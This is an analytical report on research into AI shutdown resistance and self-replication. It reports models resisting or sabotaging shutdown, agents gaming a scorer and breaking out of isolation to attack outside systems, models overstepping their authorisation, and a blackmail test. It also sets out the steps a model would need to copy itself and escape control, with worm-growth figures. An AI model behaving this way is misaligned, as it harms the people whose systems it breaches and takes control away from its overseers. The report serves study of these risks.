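In the first trials, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown and in 7 of 100 with one, according to Chin's *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published a larger version covering thirteen models in 2026. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only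 to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was also told to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Conflicting instructions explain these numbers better than a wish to survive does. The models had a task to finish, and the shutdown would interrupt it. Once they knew which instruction took priority, nearly all the resistance disappeared, although confusion can't easily explain Grok 4's remaining 2%. Thorstad also describes a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. None of them resisted, even when the team explained that it was going to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system, which should have given a system that valued its own survival a reason to resist.

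By contrast, Chin reports that the models Palisade tested resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again. The findings may be compatible, because the DeepMind team had also strongly asked its models to comply. Scheduling the shutdown after the last problem would help separate the explanations, since a model that resists only to finish its task would then have no reason to resist.

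Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from the study. It used a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, and most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He thinks the other twelve models' results may well be evidence against widespread resistance. The study's limits are real, but they also weaken that evidence, because a model that gives up a few maths problems might behave differently with more at stake.

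In December 2025, Palisade repeated the test with a physical robot. According to Chin, the robot sometimes resisted shutdown, and instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Chin does not report how often the robot resisted, so the test mainly shows that the behaviour can also occur outside a simulated computer.

### How far a sentence can move a model

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that covers more instrumental goals. It has 76 scenarios in six categories, including avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring and self-replication. The model being tested writes one response to each scenario, and a second model judges whether the response proposes or endorses such behaviour. The benchmark therefore measures what a model writes about a situation, which may differ from what it would do with real tools.

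Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used the benchmark to test how easily instructions change these responses. Each prompt ended by either telling the model to put its objective first and preserve its ability to act, or forbidding deception, replication and resistance to shutdown. The larger of two instruction-trained versions of Qwen3, an open model, gave instrumental responses 81.69% of the time with the first ending and 2.82% with the second. The rate for a version without instruction training fell only from 60% to about 25%, presumably because it was worse at following instructions.

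The experiment had no neutral ending, so it doesn't show what the models would have written unprompted. It does confirm that a sentence or two is enough for a user to add a missing tendency or for a developer to suppress an existing one. Hoscilowicz also found that larger models gave slightly fewer instrumental responses than smaller ones under the second ending. In the instruction-trained pair, the rate was 2.82% for the larger model and 4.23% for the smaller, a difference of about one scenario, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into gaps of that size.

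### Copying under pressure

Most tests of self-replication measure whether a model can copy itself when told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead gave 21 models a problem that copying could solve, without mentioning copying. Each model ran as a service on a cluster of computers, where starting more copies of a service is a normal way to handle heavy traffic.

In the first scenario, requests piled up and the model had to restore the service to a healthy state. In the second, an automated process kept closing copies of the service, and the model had to keep the service available. The model could start more copies in the group that was being closed, or set up a separate group to escape the closures. The researchers ran ten trials per scenario and recorded how often each model made more copies than the task required.

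| Model | Too many copies, heavy traffic | Too many copies, threat of closure | Escaped closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% | 40% |

Under heavy traffic, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both solved the problem in all ten trials, but Claude made 20 copies in total and Qwen made 66. They would have scored the same on a test that recorded only whether a model could copy itself. The order reversed when the models were threatened with closure. Qwen2.5-72B and o4-mini made more copies than needed less often under this threat than under heavy traffic. This is evidence against a general urge to survive, which should have led all the models to make more copies when threatened.

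Zhang and colleagues also changed the instructions in the heavy-traffic scenario for four models. When they forbade using any of the cluster's resources, o4-mini copied itself in two trials out of ten, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself. Qwen3-32B without reasoning still copied itself in nine. Zhang and colleagues praise the Claude models for complying, but their table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 kept copying itself in all ten trials.

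The researchers then added that a model that failed would be shut down and replaced. They conclude that this pressure can override a prohibition, because o4-mini's copying rose from 20% to 30%. That is one extra trial out of ten, and none of the other three models copied itself more often. Ten trials are also too few to show that a model is safe. A model that made too many copies a fifth of the time would still have an 11% chance of never doing so in ten trials.

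It is also debatable whether this copying was unasked. In the second scenario, the researchers told the model that its primary mission was to keep its service continuously available, which made a kind of survival its assigned task. The closed models, such as Claude and o4-mini, ran on their developers' computers rather than the cluster, so their "copies" were extra instances of the service and did not include the models' weights.

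An earlier test by Apollo Research came closer to self-replication in the strict sense. Apollo gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it discover that it was about to be replaced. Chin reports that o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of runs. But Apollo deliberately worded the goal strongly, and it described its tests as measuring capability rather than propensity.

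### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet, and compromised other companies' systems as well as some of OpenAI's.

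Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were instances of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

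Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper behind the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They wanted to fool this check and hoped to learn how it worked from material on Hugging Face.

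OpenAI's scorer did not make this check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack did not improve their scores.

#### Information as a means

Wijk and colleagues judge that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. It was the primary motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Sixty-six showed an interest in shared equipment or login credentials, which is resource acquisition in Omohundro's sense. These counts are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

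A hypothetical example shows why information about the scorer seemed valuable. Suppose an agent has a flag and thinks there is an 80% chance that the scorer checks where it came from. Submitting the flag openly works only if there is no check, so it has a 20% chance of success. Disguising the flag's origin first works half the time, whether or not there is a check, so it is the better option without further information. If the agent could find out whether there was a check, it would submit the flag openly when there was none and disguise its origin when there was one. This would raise its chance of success from 50% to 60% (20% + 80% × 50%).

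A strictly knowledge-seeking agent would gain 0.72 bits from the same discovery even if it could not use the information. But it would have no special interest in the scorer and would find much else to learn in a large company's private data. The agents at Hugging Face behaved differently. One of the most influential hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software it had to attack, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found none. There were a few signs of something closer to curiosity. The classification found "opportunistic exploration" in 44 of the 100 agents, and one agent mentioned the intellectual value of a piece of work in its reasoning, though it added that the work might help another agent reach its goal.

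#### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their chances of passing. They knew they would never see the results, but they wanted others to learn from them. A formal knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, would accept destruction only if it received the information first.

In many cases the sacrifice was small, because agents that had already seen a flag expected the scorer to disqualify them, and others had little time left. One agent with a large budget left concluded that its chances were probably close to nil, so ending its run was rational. Others wrote about fairness or obeying the collective. Self-preservation did not dominate their behaviour. They acted more like the agent in the earlier shutdown example that valued knowledge gained by anyone, so it could accept being switched off if others would continue the work.

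OpenAI's account also doesn't mention the agents trying to copy their own weights. They didn't need copies, since OpenAI itself had launched tens of thousands of agents. However, the agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, so the project could continue without it.

#### What the incident leaves open

OpenAI had turned off some of its public products' safeguards for these agents to measure what the models could do. In a later test, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The incident is therefore good evidence that a capable model can behave this way unasked, but we can infer little from it about how often this would happen in ordinary use.

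The investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the research model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although instances of it had taken part in the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A later Anthropic assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and reported that a search of about 481 million records had found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, an outside partner had built the test. The instructions told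 Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Along the way, it looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. None of these steps was part of the assigned task, but each was a means to the next.

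Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this. Anthropic has since said that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record after editing the evidence about whether the systems were real. Clearer signs that they were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other instances of Mythos 5, which saw single pieces of evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

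The other models responded differently to the same kind of evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

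In the four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that agents pursued goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model had deliberately been given internet access for the test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that instances of Mythos 5 did coordinate across separate test runs and used accounts that other agents had created.

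### Agents with conflicting tasks

In an August 2026 experiment, three instances of the same Claude model had to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports 120 of these contests for each model, lasting up to four hours.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and locked one another out, in some cases with programs that copied themselves. Such a program is much simpler than a copy of the model, but the model made it because self-copying makes it harder to remove, which is the reason Omohundro gives for copying. Nobody had told the agents to compete, but having goals that couldn't all be achieved and the means to interfere with one another was enough to make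 them fight.

How the fights ended depended on the model. Most contests between instances of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. The agents typically worked out that they had conflicting instructions, cleaned up and asked for a human to decide, though some truces came only after one agent had won by force. Anthropic notes that willingness to cooperate did not simply increase with capability, and that stronger models could lock out their rivals sooner. Mythos 5 also had the worst of the real-world incidents, so a good record in one setting is weak evidence of good behavior in another.

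### Five explanations

These cases could have several causes, and more than one may be at work in the same case.

Misunderstanding explains most of the shutdown results, since clearer instructions removed nearly all the resistance. It also fits the Opus 4.7 case, where the model wrongly assumed it had permission. It doesn't explain the Hugging Face attack. The agents there were confused about the scorer but not about whether they had permission, and many joined in despite writing that the attack was outside their task or unethical.

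Habits from training explain those cases better. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded them. It had also trained some agents to work together, and suspects that this led to the unauthorised messages. Palisade has suggested that resistance to shutdown has a similar origin. Training on maths and programming rewards a correct final answer, so a model may learn to get round obstacles, including an off switch. Anthropic's evidence is less clear. The company found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause.

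A habit alone would not produce plans that change with the circumstances. One agent on OpenAI's message board considered an experiment on the scorer, but dropped the idea after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and carried perhaps a 20% risk of ruining its own task. Weighing costs and benefits in this way is the kind of instrumental reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom describe. The most plausible account of the Hugging Face case combines habit and reasoning: training made the agents unusually determined to get a passing score, and they reasoned about how to get one. Their resulting instrumental goals were information, access and control over the scoring, while survival mattered much less than the standard lists suggest.

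Models might also be imitating stories about rebellious machines, which are common in the text they learn from. The best evidence for this comes from a different test, in which Anthropic let models discover that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail the executive. Chin reports that Anthropic later cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training Claude on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI. If such stories can improve a model's behaviour, stories about rebellious machines can probably make it worse. But the training combined stories with principles, so the result doesn't show how much the stories contributed, or that fiction caused the blackmail.

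Suspicion of being tested can distort the results in either direction. In the blackmail test, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real, so the test may have understated the problem. At Anthropic's outside partner, by contrast, the model used its belief that nothing was real as an excuse for doing harm. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real situation for a simulation.

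## Can current AI systems copy themselves?

Current AI systems can install and run a freely available model on another computer, and the best usually succeed if the computer has weak defences. No leading closed model copied itself in any of the main tests, because none had access to its own weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In nearly all of these tests, researchers told the system to make copies, so the results show whether systems can do so rather than how likely they are to do it unprompted.

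### What a copy needs

An AI agent consists of a model's weights, a program that runs the model and connects it to tools (usually called a harness), and a set of instructions. To make a copy that runs independently, an agent has to:

1. obtain the weights
2. find a computer that can run them
3. pay for the computing power, or hold on to it without paying
4. start the copy, with a harness and instructions
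5. keep the copy running despite crashes, unpaid bills and attempts to remove it.

Researchers usually meet some of these requirements themselves, which raises the success rate. Suppose a system meets each of the five requirements 80% of the time, and its failures are independent. It will meet all five in about 33% of attempts. If researchers provide the weights, the computer and the computing power, the system has to meet only the other two requirements, and its success rate rises to 64% even though it is no more capable.

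The success rate for a single attempt can also understate the danger. If each attempt has a 33% chance of success, a system that makes three attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody notices the failures and steps in.

### The tests of 2023 to 2025

In 2023, METR ran one of the first broad sets of tests to see whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new difficulties, an ability it called autonomous replication and adaptation. Four simple agents attempted twelve tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person. They completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. Because the tasks were separate, METR could see which skills the agents lacked but not whether an agent could combine the skills it had.

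In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether two open models, whose weights anyone can download, could carry out the whole process of copying themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B started a live, separate copy of itself in 90% of trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did so in 50%. In March 2025, the group reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves. Some had as few as 14 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, and could run on a personal computer.

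Critics objected that the Fudan researchers had supplied too much in advance, since the weights were already within the model's reach and the hardware was ready. The model only had to complete about 30 steps of programming and file handling, which language models already did well. This objection is mostly right, because the studies tested little besides the fourth requirement. Critics also pointed out that computer viruses had been copying themselves for decades, but a virus follows a fixed script, whereas these systems changed their approach when they ran into errors.

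The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) again tested separate tasks, but covered far more of the requirements for self-replication. Its 20 groups of tasks involved getting money and other resources, obtaining model weights, installing a model on new computers and keeping it there. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights out of systems with simple protections. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some companies require and to set up lasting copies. The institute concluded that the five models it tested did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

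The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. RepliBench scored each task by the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed, so a model that succeeded in only 7% of single attempts would score 52%. Ten attempts may be the fairer measure for a system that can retry without consequences, but a failed identity check or a clumsy break-in may well alert someone.

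### Breaking in and starting a copy

Palisade Research (2026) tested several of the requirements together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to break into another computer through a security flaw and start a model there, along with a copy of its own harness and instructions. The researchers tested four kinds of flaw.

| Model doing the copying | Model it installed | Successful attempts |
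|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |

The smaller Qwen model did better than the larger one, but it is also a newer version, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. The smaller model needed only one A100, a graphics processor made for data centres.

Success rates have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in about 5% of attempts in May 2025, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.6, so the best current systems could probably exceed its 81% in this test. The website Live in the Future extrapolated from three results that the rate would reach 95% between late 2026 and early 2027, but called its method crude. The forecast applies only to targets as weak as Palisade's.

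A copy can then attack another computer. If every copy makes one attempt and has a 33% chance of success, the chance of three successes in a row is less than 4%. But a copy that tries four targets will make 1.3 new copies on average, which is enough for the number of copies to grow. At a success rate of 6%, it would have to try 17 targets to make one new copy on average.

Claude's 81% success rate applies only to the first copy, because Claude installs a Qwen model, which then has to make the next copy. If the Qwen model succeeds 33% of the time, the chance of two successes in a row is 27%, compared with 66% if Claude could make both attempts.

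Euronews called the study the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). The Fudan researchers had made a similar claim more than a year earlier, but Palisade's experiment also required the agent to break into the second computer before using it. Palisade's researchers chose vulnerable targets, however, and told the agents what to do. Palisade also built a public simulator of how far agents would spread if they could hack equally well in the real world. The main question its experiment leaves open is whether they could.

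The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI acting on its own. The experiment supports the concern about criminals more directly, because the AI was told to spread and a criminal could give the same instruction.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested an AI worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another, on a mixed network of Linux, Windows and household devices. The worm ran open models on the machines it captured, so it gained computing power as it spread. It detected vulnerabilities about 80% of the time and exploited about 53% of those it detected. After breaking into a machine, it copied itself about 88% of the time, with the help of some ready-made tools.

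Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%. Perfect copying would have raised this to only 42%, whereas exploiting every vulnerability the worm detected would have raised it to 70%. Getting into a machine was therefore harder for the worm than copying itself, and better hacking skills would increase its spread more than better copying skills would.

### Small models on household devices

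The computers in the Palisade test were suited to running large models, and most such machines belong to companies that monitor them closely. Anthropic therefore looked at cheap devices that nobody monitors. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) predicted that small models might be only months away from replicating across smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman based this on several experiments, each covering a different part of the process.

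#### Running a model on cheap hardware

Zhou and Freeman bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and ran Google's Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model, across all of them. Each box held only part of the model because its 4 gigabytes of memory were too little for the whole. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 量子位, reports that the researchers divided and installed the model themselves. The experiment therefore showed that such devices could host a capable model, but not that a model could copy itself onto them without help.

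The boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes, and the 31 million tokens of Claude's first work on the Riemann hypothesis would take two and a half years. A model running this slowly could still do work that tolerates long delays, but it would be poor at research.

#### Installing a model on unfamiliar hardware

In another experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. According to 量子位, the installer was Qwen3.5-9B and it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a different model of similar size.

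The researchers also let each generation of the installer leave notes about its mistakes for the next. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, without any change to the model's weights. Access to advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 made no difference, apparently because the small model could not formulate useful questions.

#### Spreading from one device to the next

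The most complete test used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. An AI worm started on one of them and had to find the others, copy its files to them and get a model working on each. With GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that smaller models could manage individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence.

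Zhou and Freeman simplified the task considerably. The devices accepted connections without a password or other login, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps. The model that GLM-5.2 installed was again Llama 3.1 8B, so GLM-5.2 was not copying its own weights. According to Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

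Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, was harsher. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed", because Anthropic's software started the programs, told them to spread and left the targets open. He is right that it did not show small models spreading on their own. The targets' lack of a login is a more serious gap than the instruction to spread, although the agents in the experiments by Palisade and by Guan and colleagues did have to break into their targets. None of the experiments combined a small model, defended devices and cheap hardware.

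#### The forecast of months

Zhou and Freeman estimate that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They say that small models able to replicate their own weights "may be possible soon after".

The first part of the forecast is plausible because small models have improved quickly, but matching GLM-5.2 in this test would not be enough. Even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes. That is nearly four times the memory of one TV box, and Anthropic used 15 boxes for a slightly smaller model. To copy itself onto such hardware, a model would have to take over a group of devices, split itself across them and keep enough of them connected. The eight-device test did not involve anything like this. Better-equipped devices would make the task easier.

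In his own experiment, Saxton ran the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a small, cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that also controlled his lights. The model passed six of eight checks, but when he asked for a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it produced a command to switch the light on. The 4-billion-parameter version needed about 3.6 gigabytes, and the computer had only 3 free. The test used only six prompts on one evening, but it fits the larger pattern that models small enough for one such device are not yet reliable, while more capable ones need several devices or a better one.

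### What each test covered

The high success rates come from tests in which researchers supplied many of the five requirements or made them easy to meet.

| Test | Obtaining the weights | Finding a computer | Holding the computing power | Starting the copy | Keeping it running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | Already within reach | Supplied | Supplied | Tested | Little evidence |
| RepliBench | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks | Separate tasks |
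| Palisade Research | Open model | Tested on vulnerable targets | Came with the captured computer | Tested | Long enough to attack again |
| Guan and colleagues | Open model | Tested on a mixed network | Came with the captured machines | Tested with ready-made tools | Long enough to attack again |
| Zhou and Freeman, TV boxes | Open model | Supplied | Supplied | Done by the researchers | Not tested |
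| Zhou and Freeman, eight devices | Different open model | Tested without logins | Came with the open devices | Tested | Long enough to spread again |

The last column has the weakest evidence. A copy that runs for an hour in an isolated network doesn't have to survive restarts by the device's owner, evade a security team or pay bills. A system that copied itself in case it was shut down would need the copies to last much longer.

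### Why a frontier model is harder to copy

Systems copied their own weights only in the tests with open models. Claude and GPT installed Qwen because they had no access to their own weights. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and an agent running elsewhere exchanges text with it over the internet. The agent doesn't receive the file that contains the model, just as a person using a search engine doesn't receive a copy of its software.

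Size is another obstacle. Nolan reports that some frontier models (the largest and most capable ones) may have more than 5 trillion parameters. The table below compares a model of that size with the one on the TV boxes, assuming 4 bits per parameter, a connection of 100 megabits a second and graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

| | 26 billion parameters, open | 5 trillion parameters, closed |
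|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Available for anyone to download | On the developer's protected computers |
| Size of the file | 13 gigabytes | 2,500 gigabytes |
| Time to send it | 17 minutes | 2.3 days |
| Processors needed to hold it | 1 | 32 |

Sending the file is probably the smallest of these difficulties. It would take about half an hour over a connection a hundred times faster, which is ordinary in a data centre. To escape, a frontier model would still have to get access to its weights, find 32 expensive processors that nobody else was using, and keep them without attracting attention. Improvements that let smaller models do the same work would make this easier, but the model would still need access to its weights.

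A closed model could copy its harness and instructions to a new computer, without its weights, and use a paid account to keep calling the original model. The copy would be as capable as the original, but it would need money, and the developer could stop it by closing the account.

Installing a different model produces an agent that can run without the developer, but it is less capable and may not pursue the instructions in the same way. In Omohundro's terms, it is a proxy agent rather than a copy. A Qwen model with a 33% success rate does about two fifths as well as Claude at 81%. If the gap in research ability were similar, the replacement would fall short of the three quarters needed in the earlier shutdown example, so even an agent that values knowledge no matter who learns it would have reason to protect itself.

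### Rogue deployments inside a company

A model can also run without permission on computers that already host it. A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents working outside their developer's knowledge or control. METR examined whether this could happen inside AI companies in a May 2026 report. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta cooperated by explaining how they use unreleased models internally. According to the podcast host Wiblin, this was the first systematic study of the question, and no existing regulation was designed to measure the risk.

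METR concluded that AI models now had the means, motive and opportunity to operate small rogue deployments in pursuit of goals their developers might not share. This goes further than the replication tests, because motive concerns what models are inclined to do, not just what they can do. The conclusion also fits the later break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents organised themselves through channels OpenAI had not intended them to use.

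Frontier models have been found not to copy their own weights easily, but a model that would fail nearly every step of replication outside an AI company could still be able to run a rogue deployment inside one. Inside the company, the weights are already on suitable computers, and the company pays for the electricity. Agents that are allowed to start other agents as part of their work may need only to start some extra ones and keep them from being noticed.

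An unauthorized internal deployment is easy to overlook only while it is small. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents and ten more appear without permission. They would use 0.01% of the total computing power. Ten thousand more would use 10%, and somebody would probably ask why the company's other work had slowed down. The deployment also stops when the company turns off the computers, unless it has already found a way to run elsewhere. To do that, it would need to meet the same five requirements as any other copy.

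## Why would self-replicating AI be hard to stop, and what do safety rules say about it?

A company can end a rogue deployment on its own computers by turning them off. Once copies run on machines that belong to thousands of different people, nobody can turn them all off, and any copy the defenders miss can start the spread again. If defenders had a 99% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they would have a 37% chance of finding all of 100 copies and a 0.004% chance of finding all of 1,000.

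How far this applies depends on where the model runs. Nolan points out that the largest models need data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down, whereas anyone can download a small open model and no company controls where it runs. In Zhou and Freeman's test on eight simulated household devices, the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, but this would not work against a worm that ran its directing model on the devices it captured.

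A system that can copy itself is also harder to assess before its release. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, who ran METR's 2023 tests, warned that it may become much harder to determine the limits of a system's capabilities once it can gain resources, copy itself and adapt. Developers test a model with a certain amount of computing power and certain tools, and copies that acquire more of either may do things the model couldn't do in the tests.

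### Growth against removal

Suppose an AI worm has 100 copies. Each day, every copy makes *b* new copies on average, and defenders remove a fraction *d* of the existing ones. After *t* days, the expected number of copies is

*N* = 100 × (1 + *b* − *d*)ᵗ.

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of a worm made of small models to double within days. If *b* is 0.26 and nobody removes any copies, the number doubles every three days.

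| Copies removed each day | Expected copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | about 102,600 |
| 20% | 574 |
| 26% | 100 |
| 30% | 29 |
| 40% | 1 |

A small difference between how fast the worm copies itself and how fast defenders remove the copies can decide whether it spreads or dies out. If defenders remove 24% of the copies a day, the worm grows by 2% a day and has about 138,000 copies after a year. If they remove 28%, it shrinks by 2% a day and has almost certainly died out by then.

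A single raid that leaves some copies running only delays the worm. Removing 90% of the copies once, without changing how fast the rest are copied or removed, sets the worm back by 116 days if it was growing by 2% a day, but by only ten days if it was doubling every three days. In 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers, and arrested some of the people behind it, but it was spreading again within a year.

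A fast response from defenders matters most at the start, when the copies may still die out by chance. If defenders remove copies at half the rate at which copies reproduce, the descendants of a single copy have a 50% chance of dying out. The chance that ten separate lines all die out is about 0.1%.

A worm also slows down as it runs out of vulnerable devices, but it can still persist. Suppose there are a million such devices. The copying rate *b* starts at 0.26 and falls in proportion to the share of devices already captured, while the removal rate *d* stays at 0.13. The worm then levels off at 500,000 devices, where new infections replace copies as fast as defenders remove them. To get rid of it, defenders would have to fix the vulnerability in the devices as well as remove the copies.

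### Which copy did it?

People can't punish or correct a system unless they know which system acted. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and one of the systems involved connects the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and the others all report that they followed instructions.

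They distinguish two kinds of identity that the law must establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to the person responsible for it. "Thick" identity separates one AI agent from another by identifying a lasting unit with consistent goals that a penalty can affect. Fining one copy for what another did would deter neither, unless they share the goal that the fine obstructs.

Their solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by people and run by AIs. It would hold the money and computing power its AIs need, and every action in its name would carry a digital certificate. AIs that wanted to keep these resources would have a reason to share control only with others that had the same goals. The proposal turns resource acquisition, usually a cause for concern, into a means of control. But it works only on AIs that need legal property. A copy running on a hijacked television box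 already has computing power, so it would have no reason to register.

### Survival without a plan to survive

The model of growth and removal treats all copies alike. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 copies are easy to notice, and defenders remove 20% of them a day. The other ten happen to run only at night, so defenders remove only 10% of them a day. Both kinds make copies at a rate of 15% a day, and each new copy runs at the same times as the one that made it. By day 46 only 188 copies remain, half of each kind, and the defenders may well think they are winning. By day 90 there are 817 copies, and all but ten run only at night.

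The tendency to last has become common even though no copy reasoned about how to last. This is a second route to self-preservation, and it requires no final goal, planning or long time horizon. Gallow's and Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence don't apply here because they concern what agents would want and choose.

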